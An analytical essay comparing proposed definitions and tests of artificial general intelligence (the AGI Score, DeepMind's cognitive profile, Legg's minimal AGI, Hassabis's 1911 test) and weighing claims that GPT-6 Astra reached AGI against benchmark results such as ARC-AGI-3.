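A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. In retrieval, it earned four of the six points for producing ideas quickly and none of the four for not inventing facts. One question used to test for invented facts is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought one.

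In August 2026 the project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody else appears to have published a full grading of a 2026 model, although the paper invites anyone to do so. One likely reason is that grading takes a lot of work. It includes showing a system films up to three hours long, asking it questions about them, and testing what it remembers days later.

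### Who would score 100%

The paper gives a numerical pass mark for many of the tasks. A system earns both points for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It earns all three points for writing if it gets a grade of 4 out of 6 on essays from the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school. To earn the points for not inventing facts, it must make up answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on the SimpleQA test, without searching the web.

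The level required for full marks varies by ability. On speed, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. In physics, it needs the top grade in two US school exams, which often puts a candidate in roughly the top fifth. Induction, the ability to work out the rule behind a pattern, requires a result in the top tenth on Raven's Progressive Matrices, where people pick the shape that completes a grid. Mathematics requires competition algebra and university calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than anyone with a college degree.

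Most well-educated adults would therefore score less than 100%. A history professor who does better than 80% of people on Raven's puzzles and has forgotten all her calculus would lose two points for each. She would lose another point for being unable to generate short videos, such as one of a bear catching a fish, which nobody can do unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues include pictures and videos as a rough measure of imagination, and acknowledge that people often need tools to put a complicated mental image on paper.

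Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote a dozen books. She couldn't have earned the 20 points for vision and hearing, or most of those for working memory, which also depend on sight and sound. Her example suggests that a score of 100% is too strict a requirement for general intelligence, even if such a score is good evidence of it. A system could match almost every educated person at everything they can do and still not be AGI by this definition.

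A few requirements are lenient. A system earns full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so one that knew no chemistry could still score 100%.

### A list of tasks that anyone can grade

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI with a list of tasks, and graders can use whatever tests are best at the time. The paper emphasises that the definition "is not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". It names existing datasets for some tasks, but usually treats a good result on them as necessary but not sufficient to show that a system can do the task. A fixed set of questions rarely covers everything a task involves, and developers can train on it.

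This lets the tests improve without changing the definition, but two graders may also use different questions and reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They expect people to publish their own estimates, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Some differences are almost inevitable, because two points of the score depend on whether a system's voice sounds natural, and two people hearing the same recording can easily disagree about that.

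Their remedy for contamination, where a system has already seen the answers in training, also relies on the grader's judgement. They advise rewording the questions or writing similar new ones, and they make many of the pass marks conditional on such checks, but they don't specify how far a score may drop before the system fails. If a system solves 96% of the original word problems and 93% of the reworded ones, one grader could conclude that it had memorised some answers and fail it, while another could attribute the difference to chance.

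The induction test uses two private sets of Raven's puzzles. This protects better against contamination, but an outsider can't check those four points with the same puzzles.

### Combining the ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading". A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and still be severely limited by what they call "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

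Fourati objects to the addition itself, because it allows excellence in one ability to make up for the complete absence of another. His alternative uses the generalised means M(p) described earlier, where a lower p penalises uneven abilities more heavily. He replaces any zero with 0.000001 and averages the results for every value of p from −1 to 1:

Score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M(p) dp

GPT-5's score on the 58% profile falls to 50% at p = 0.5 and to almost zero at p = −0.5, so its average is only 24%. GPT-4's average is 7%.

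The range affects the result as much as the formula does. If Fourati had averaged from 0 to 1, which still penalises unevenness, GPT-5 would have scored about 46%. He supports the 24% figure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. Both are closer to 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%, but this is weak evidence because the percentages have no common unit. GPT-5 might have scored 58% on easier puzzles, and the same argument would then have supported the ordinary average.

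Fourati also shows that the problem recurs within each ability. GPT-5 earned its 6% for hearing by transcribing speech and speaking fairly naturally, but it scored nothing for distinguishing the sounds in words, keeping a rhythm or judging music. Replacing the sum of these parts with a weighted geometric mean lowers GPT-5's hearing result from 60% of the human level to about 1%.

The corrected 57% profile shows how sensitive the stricter rules are to a single zero. The last column adds one point for memory storage, a point GPT-5 could have earned by remembering the plot of a short story for two days.

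| Combination rule | GPT-5 as graded | With one point for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 0.000001 | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 0.01 | 39% | 49% |
| Lowest ability | 0% | 10% |

A replacement of 0.01 treats GPT-5's memory storage as 1% of the human level, and 0.000001 treats it as 0.0001%. The test can't distinguish these values from each other or from zero, because the smallest award is a tenth of the marks for an ability. Yet the geometric mean is 39% with the first value and 15% with the second.

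### The last item before 100%

The choice of rule for combining the ability scores doesn't affect whether a system reaches 100%. The ordinary average, geometric mean and lowest value of the ten scores each equal 100% if and only if every ability scores 100%, because no ability can score higher than that to make up for a shortfall in another. A system that lacks a single point scores 99% by the ordinary average, 99% by the geometric mean and 90% by its lowest ability, so it isn't AGI under any of the three rules.

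Hendrycks and Fourati could therefore disagree about every intermediate score and still agree on when a system had reached AGI. Google DeepMind's levels lack this advantage, because whether a system has reached a level can depend on how "most tasks" is interpreted. The AGI Score also settles some cases that the levels leave open. For example, a grader can't ignore an inability to read a clock with hands, because two points depend on several tests of visual reasoning, one of which requires more than 80% on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks.

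The drawback is that the verdict depends on the item the system does worst on and on whoever grades it. One of the speed tasks is to use a computer mouse to sketch a very rough outline of a Tyrannosaurus rex. If a system has earned the other 99 points, its status as AGI could depend on whether a grader accepts the sketch.

Even careful graders would often get the final verdict wrong. Suppose the marks come in 80 separate awards, and a grader wrongly refuses one award in a hundred. A system that deserved every mark would receive them all with a probability of

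0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

It would fail more than half the time. The organisers could reduce this problem by having several people grade each item and using the majority grade, or by setting the AGI threshold at 95%. But at 95% the rules for combining scores again give different results, since a system could reach that average with only half the marks for memory storage.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

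A deeper objection is that tests designed for people may measure something else in an AI system. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot is dead. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote the paper and also worked on the AGI Score.

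Their argument starts from a standard model of test results:

X = α + λξ + e

Here X is someone's result on one question, and ξ is the ability that the question is meant to measure. λ measures how strongly the result depends on that ability, α is how easy the question is, and e is everything else that affects the result, including luck. Psychologists estimate α and λ from the answers of many people. They can compare two groups fairly only if the question has measurement invariance, which means that members of either group with the same ability have the same chance of each result.

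Training on similar puzzles can raise a model's test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a person and a model are equally good at discovering new rules, but the model has trained on thousands of grid puzzles and the person has never seen one. The model will probably do better on Raven's puzzles, because its score partly reflects practice.

Researchers have also looked for the human pattern of abilities in AI systems, and mostly haven't found it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac expected language models to show several of the theory's separate factors, including reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They found one general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation in results, and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded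 Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models on ten benchmarks.

This is compatible with the jagged profile of GPT-5. If three models scored 20, 40 and 60 on a mathematics test and 2, 4 and 6 on a memory test, one factor would explain all the results because they rise together perfectly. Yet every model would score ten times as high in mathematics as in memory. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the general factor may largely reflect the models' size and the amount of training data.

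In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with people. They gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with data from the original human studies. They then tested whether a model's score on one task was easier to predict from other tasks in the same psychological category, such as working memory, than from a random group of tasks of the same size. The psychologists' categories had no reliable advantage.

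The models also made different mistakes than people. People correctly repeated nine digits in order 33% of the time, and the models 75%. But people correctly repeated just three digits backwards 96% of the time, and the models only 61%. In both tasks the digits stayed in the text the model was processing, so Hou and colleagues don't treat the results as a measure of memory capacity. A person who could keep looking at the list would also repeat it very well. The same doubt applies to the AGI Score's text-based memory tasks, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full marks. The models in the study weren't the strongest available, so newer ones may no longer make the same mistakes, but the digits stay visible to them too.

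Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of the objection. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning are good predictors of people's performance on other mental tasks, but may not be for AI systems. That is one reason they give reasoning the same weight as everything else. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) offers the further defence that a theory of human abilities can help test designers cover a wide range of tasks, even if AI systems don't share the human pattern of abilities. But evidence that the theory is useful for choosing tasks isn't evidence that a high score predicts anything else, and each further use of the score needs its own support.

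How much the objection matters depends on the item. Nobody needs an AI system to complete grid puzzles or repeat digits backwards, so those tasks matter only if they reveal a broader ability, which Sühr and colleagues doubt. Other items test abilities that are useful in themselves. If a system can't remember a client's instructions from last week, or invents a quotation from Churchill, the failure matters whether or not the underlying process resembles a person's. The AGI Score is more defensible as a record of which tasks a system can do than as a measurement of its intelligence.

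### Workarounds for missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses. One example is making up for missing long-term memory with a very long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A programmer can paste in an entire codebase at the start of each session, so the model appears to remember it. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Another example is letting a model search the web so that it invents fewer facts.

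To exclude such workarounds, the memory tests run in a new session with external tools switched off, and the test for invented facts doesn't allow searching. These rules apply to 14 of the 100 points. If GPT-5 had earned all 14 using notes and a search engine, its score would have risen from 57% to 71%.

The rules are unclear in two ways. Many chatbots can save notes about a user and read them in a later conversation. If the developer built this feature into the product, one grader could count it as part of the system and another as an external tool. The paper also requires "48 hours' worth of experiences" between learning something and recalling it, which could mean either two days in which the system does nothing else or as much new material as a person would take in over two days. A system that saves a phone number to a file can easily recall it in the first case, but in the second it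 has to find the number among everything else it has saved.

It's also debatable whether workarounds should count against a system. A secretary with a poor memory who keeps excellent notes may be better at the job than a colleague who never writes anything down. Graders who, like Burnell and colleagues, prefer to test a whole system with its tools could reasonably award marks that Hendrycks and colleagues withhold. The practical question is whether the notes still work after a month of complicated projects, which graders could test by allowing notes and making the delay much longer.

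### The AGI Score and the six choices

The AGI Score specifies more than any earlier definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones rates it highly for testability and for specifying a comparison group, but considers it only partly stable because its weights and memory conditions are still open to revision. No one else has applied these ratings.

| Choice | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten abilities, each with narrower ones and examples | The exact questions, and when a good result on a dataset is enough |
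| Comparison group | A well-educated adult | Which adult, since the standard varies from average to the top tenth |
| Pass mark | 100% overall, with numerical marks for many tasks | Marks for tasks that people grade by eye or ear, and how many attempts count |
| Combination rule | Equal weights, and all the rules agree at 100% | How to interpret a score below 100% |
| Test setup | No tools for some tasks, and a new session for memory | Built-in notes, and the tools allowed elsewhere |
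| Judge | Anyone may grade | Whose result stands when graders differ, and by when |

Testers must also specify how long a system may think. GPT-5 can answer quickly or spend more time reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues used its automatic setting, which chooses between the two. Long reasoning helps with difficult puzzles but lowers scores on speed tests, because thinking time counts towards the limit. A grader who used the slow mode for puzzles and the fast mode for speed tests might give the same model a higher total.

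The open question about the judge matters most near the top of the scale. If one grader gives a system 100% and another gives it 98%, the paper has no procedure for choosing between them, so the graders can reach different verdicts on AGI. But they can compare their marks line by line and find the two points on which they differ. It is much easier to settle whether a voice sounds natural or a sketch looks like a dinosaur than whether a machine is intelligent.

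## Google DeepMind's cognitive profile of 2026

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a large sample of people, then reporting where the system falls among them. They list the AGI Score among earlier efforts that lack "robust comparisons to human performance". A grader can calculate that score without testing any people, because its pass marks are already set. The proposal could supply the measurements missing from Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which defined levels by percentile but came without a benchmark. Morris, Legg and Dafoe worked on both the proposal and Levels of AGI.

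### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which draw on several of the others at once.

| Faculty | What it covers | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text | Telling which direction a siren is coming from |
| Generation | Producing speech, text and actions | Reading a story aloud with feeling |
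| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Following one conversation in a noisy room |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | Picking up a card game by watching it |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Working out who ate the last biscuit |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Realising that you don't know an answer |
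| Executive functions | Planning, self-restraint and flexibility | Changing route when a road is closed |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field | Finding the mistake in a set of accounts |
| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding people and responding well | Noticing that a guest wants to go home |

The AGI Score also has ten abilities, but they don't include attention, metacognition, executive functions or social cognition. Speed counts for a tenth of the score, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

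Some entries are hard to apply to a machine. Generation includes controlling a body or a robot, and it isn't clear whether a chatbot should lose marks for being unable to do that. It also includes forming internal thoughts, which Burnell and colleagues concede may be impossible to evaluate. Perception includes hearing, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A system that can't process sound would do very badly at perception if the testers included hearing, but might do very well if they left it out.

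### From test scores to a profile

Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty with private, independently audited tasks that isolate it, vary in format and range from easy to hard for people. A sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a US high-school diploma would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. The profile then shows what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. If the system beats 830 of 1,000 people at memory and 310 at social cognition, it is at the 83rd percentile for memory and the 31st for social cognition.

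The paper describes three possible patterns. A system below the median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at everything.

Being above the median on everything is harder than it may sound. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the share of people who managed it would be

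0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about one person in a thousand. The true share is larger because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, but it can't exceed half. Burnell and colleagues write that a system lagging behind humans on any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "humans" means the median of the sample, most people don't have that generality either.

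Burnell and colleagues don't identify any of the three patterns as AGI. Even for a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, they call for "further scrutiny" before anyone draws a conclusion, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. A sample of 1,000 adults might include no research mathematicians or simultaneous interpreters. They also considered a stronger test that requires a system to match the best person in the sample on each faculty. The uncertainty of that standard is hard to estimate because one exceptional person can change it.

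This caution is reasonable, but the paper doesn't specify what the further scrutiny would involve or when it would end. As with the Levels of AGI, a low result on one faculty is enough to deny that a system has human generality, but even a perfect-looking profile can't confirm that it has reached AGI, so a sceptic could accept the profile and still withhold the verdict indefinitely.

### Lawyers and other adults

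The 2023 framework compared a system only with adults who had the relevant skill, and changing the comparison group can reverse a result. Suppose 1,000 adults and an AI system each draft a lease for a shop. The five adults who are lawyers all write better leases than the system, and the other 995 write worse ones. The system has outperformed 99.5% of the general sample, which puts it at the 99th percentile. Among people who know how to draft a lease, it comes last, well short of the 50th percentile that the Competent level requires.

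Combining tasks into faculties can hide specialist weaknesses even further. Burnell and colleagues place legal, medical and financial knowledge together under memory, and leave open how to calculate a faculty's overall score. The simplest method they mention is to combine the results of its tasks directly. With a plain average, the scores could look like this:

| | Law | Medicine | Finance | Average |
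|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 20 | 20 | 43 |
| Doctor | 20 | 90 | 20 | 43 |
| Accountant | 20 | 20 | 90 | 43 |
| AI system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The system has the highest average, although a specialist beats it in every field.

A shopkeeper deciding whether to hire a lawyer needs the 2023 comparison. The 2026 comparison is better for judging whether a system has the range of abilities that people generally have, since hardly anyone is a lawyer, a doctor and an accountant at once. But readers could easily mistake "99th percentile" for expert work.

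### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues defend testing a system with its tools, partly by arguing that results for the model alone wouldn't represent how the system performs in use and that the human brain also has connected modules. They admit that the verdict then depends on the software around the model.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a special test setup. The benchmark puts AI agents in interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal. If testers judge whole systems, the model with that setup and the model without it are different systems, and each needs its own profile. A claim that "GPT-6.2 Astra" has reached some percentile is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setup.

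Giving people the same tools as the AI system makes the comparison fairer but means more testing. If a developer adds web search to a chatbot, the testers have to repeat the affected tasks with people who can search too. Some systems can also call on other AI systems, and if the people in the sample could do the same, the test would partly measure how well adults use an AI assistant.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

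Burnell and colleagues judged that good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. So Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, ran a competition for new tests in these five areas. It offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Submissions were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

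nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test by Eros GenAI of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also relays complaints from users of the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. If they are right, the main worry is that the judges may not have checked entries closely, since AI-written tasks can still be good.

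Turn Bench, a prizewinner in the executive functions category, is a good entry but far from a finished measurement. It is a set of simple games, which the blogger zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In some, a player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In other games, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which, and zxsimon's five human testers found these quite trivial.

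Turn Bench therefore has tasks that are easy for people and hard for some AI systems, as the protocol specifies. But five testers are far too few for a profile, since each person makes up 20% of the sample. zxsimon also doubts that success in the games predicts success in real work, and notes that a model's score depends on how well the prompt brings out its abilities.

Some entries' scores can't be compared with a human percentile. The metacognition test *Prajna-Bench* (2026) ranks seven models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first at 0.58. Its leaderboard doesn't include people, so it can't show whether a typical adult would score 0.4 or 0.9. An entry described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) sets shift-scheduling problems and scores models against the best possible schedule. This standard is exact, but a system could fall short of it and still outperform every human scheduler.

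The competition also conflicted with the protocol's requirement that tests be private. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, the intended outcome included open-source results. Other researchers can build on a published benchmark, but AI developers can also train models on it. A profile would therefore need new private versions of the winning tasks.

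Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a profile of any real system. All three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. The company's next Kaggle test, Humanity's First Exam, instead uses 544 prompts to test how reliably models answer simple questions. Kelly (2026), who also worked on the cognitive framework, announced it in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. A three-week hackathon offers $50,000 to people who find more tasks that leading models fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

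According to the accompanying paper, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of that exam's questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and close variants. Burnell and colleagues want testers to report this kind of uncertainty, but don't specify how many attempts a percentile should cover. On tasks that nearly everyone gets right, a drop of ten points could move a system from the top of the human sample to the bottom in a profile.

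### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg's "minimal AGI" is a lower bar than the 99th percentile. The Decoder describes it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg uses "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human minds have achieved, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably be close to minimal AGI, but it might not pass Legg's test, in which teams spend months searching for weaknesses. For example, an inability to read clocks might not show in an average score for perception, but the teams would probably find it.

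Legg had earlier put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. On 25 November 2026 he raised it to over 50% before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). To check the forecast, someone would have to decide whether a system must only exist before 2028 or must also have passed the test by then. If a developer finished a system in October 2027 and the teams searched it for six months without finding a weakness, it would not pass until after the deadline.

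### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein arrived at in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

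A major advantage of the test is that physicists already know the answer, so they can check the system's result. The Sun's gravity slightly bends starlight that passes close to it. In 1911 Einstein predicted about half the angle that general relativity gives, and astronomers' measurements in 1919 supported the larger figure. A system that only repeated his 1911 paper would therefore get the wrong angle.

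Testers who know the answer can also easily help the system by accident. A modern preface in a scanned 1905 textbook could reveal the theory, and so could a prompt that asks whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time. If the system produced 10,000 theories and a physicist picked the right one, the physicist would have done part of the work. A fair test would require the system to choose one theory itself.

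Nobody can run the test on an existing chatbot, because its training data covers relativity. The developers would have to train a new system on text from before 1912, which is a much smaller collection. Success would show what their methods could achieve, but it wouldn't establish that any product on sale was AGI. Failure might mean only that there was too little text to train a capable system.

Deriving general relativity is also far too strict a standard for human-level ability, since almost nobody could do it. It's closer to a standard for Legg's full AGI. Passing would be strong evidence of scientific originality, but Hassabis himself complains that current systems are inconsistent across domains and sometimes fail at simple mathematics, and a system that derived general relativity could still have that fault.

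| Choice | Cognitive profile | Minimal AGI | 1911 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten faculties, with many tests still to be written | What people typically do, with no list | Deriving general relativity |
| Comparison group | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Most people | None |
| Pass mark | Percentiles, none of them tied to AGI | Handling the tasks, with no stated score | The theory, with no stated check |
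| Combination rule | The weakest faculty decides the pattern | Every task, with no weakness found later | None needed |
| Test setup | The whole system, with the same tools for people | Searchers have full access, but its tools are open | Training data up to 1911, with human help left open |
| Judge | A third party audits the results, but nobody decides on AGI | Teams of searchers, not yet chosen | Not specified |

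Forecasts from the same company can therefore refer to very different achievements. In 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years, so by the end of 2029 at the latest (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He requires AGI to have all the cognitive abilities people have, whereas Legg's 65% chance before 2028 is for minimal AGI. Legg expected full AGI to follow three to six years after that. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year later than Hassabis expects.

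## GPT-6 Astra judged by each definition

In the autumn of 2026, Legg and Hassabis still described AGI as a future development. By then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said it was already here. Both were referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

### The claims

Brockman ended a press briefing that day with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He also told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's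 contract with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

His colleagues had given different answers days earlier. 虎嗅 relays an interview in which Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but would have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would be willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company was 80% of the way there. The three men presumably had access to the same test results, so they probably disagreed more about what "AGI" means than about what the model could do.

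Huang wrote three days after the release that AGI had arrived. But he had already said on a podcast in March 2026 that he thought AGI had been achieved, as 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. If he was right in March, Astra can't have brought it about. In 2024 he had defined AGI as passing almost every exam designed for people, but in September neither he nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. Both also had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's systems.

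### The replies

Few researchers outside OpenAI agreed, although many thought the model was a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it impressive but expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks. He thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He also complained that early access had gone to enthusiasts but not sceptics.

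In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), two Australian researchers objected to OpenAI's claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he was confident people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim by.

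Walsh's objection is easy to test, because anyone can collect things that eight-year-olds do and try them on Astra. Tests can't settle Johnson's objection until people agree on a definition of AGI. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI, but her argument better supports withholding judgment.

The older AGI researchers also disagreed among themselves. Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, several years before the announcement.

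The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, attempted a more systematic assessment in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026. It compares Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, earning a university degree and doing ordinary paid jobs. A table gives each test, what it evaluates and Astra's result. The society found that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions.

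Some of the table's entries rest on evidence from earlier models. The entry is "Prior GPT evidence" for Turing's test and for a test that requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for. A new model can probably do most of what an older one could, but not everything. Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of banking support and scientific programming, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

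One rule on the list comes close to being decidable. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. They set the tasks and the passing score in advance, which Brockman and Huang did not do.

### Astra's scores

OpenAI published these results at the release, apart from the lower ARC-AGI-3 figure, which came from the foundation that runs that test.

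| Test | What the system has to do | Astra | Best other model in OpenAI's tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | 62.7% or 99.9% | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks on a computer, with credit for partial success | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out professional projects | 59.3% | 55.5% |
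| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out workflows like those in an office | 41.4% | 31.4% |

The tables compare Astra with other models but not with people, so they don't show whether its score of 41.4% on AutomationBench is better or worse than a typical office worker's.

It's also unclear whether Astra was the most capable model available. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts it first on an index by the research organisation Epoch AI, with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it 61 on another index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Both indexes combine many tests into one score, but they choose and weight the tests differently. Anyone who called Astra AGI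 because of its overall score on the second index would also have to call Fable 5.1 AGI.

TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within days. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and an engineer at another company said such late changes are routine. The changes may well be innocent, but a definition can settle a dispute only if both sides accept the same results, and these results changed while people were already arguing about them.

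### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the software around the model. In the standard setup, Astra starts each step with only the notes it saved. In the other setup, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
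|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Preserving Astra's reasoning made more difference to its score than increasing its reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning effort in OpenAI's setup than at maximum effort in the standard one. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

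OpenAI's table compares the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the test in the standard setup. TNW points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

Both setups are defensible. OpenAI's is arguably closer to the conditions for ARC Prize's human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. It also relies on features any paying developer can use. The foundation wants a setup that treats every company's model alike, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score is more informative for deciding whether to use Astra, and the lower one for judging how much the model itself improved.

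The test also has an unusually good human comparison. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the foundation took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. This median excludes players who gave up, so it represents the typical successful player, who is harder to beat than the typical player. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

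Even so, ARC Prize wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap.

Astra's score soon stopped being unusual. With software written by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5, a model that predates Astra, went from 30.2% to clearing every level. By 20 November, the ARC Prize results page listed four newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%. If a near-perfect score were enough to make a system AGI, several companies would have built AGI by then.

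### Reliability

None of these scores shows how long a task Astra can complete reliably. METR measures this with a time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means a system should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

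GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that it had an even chance on each task. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on it for those.

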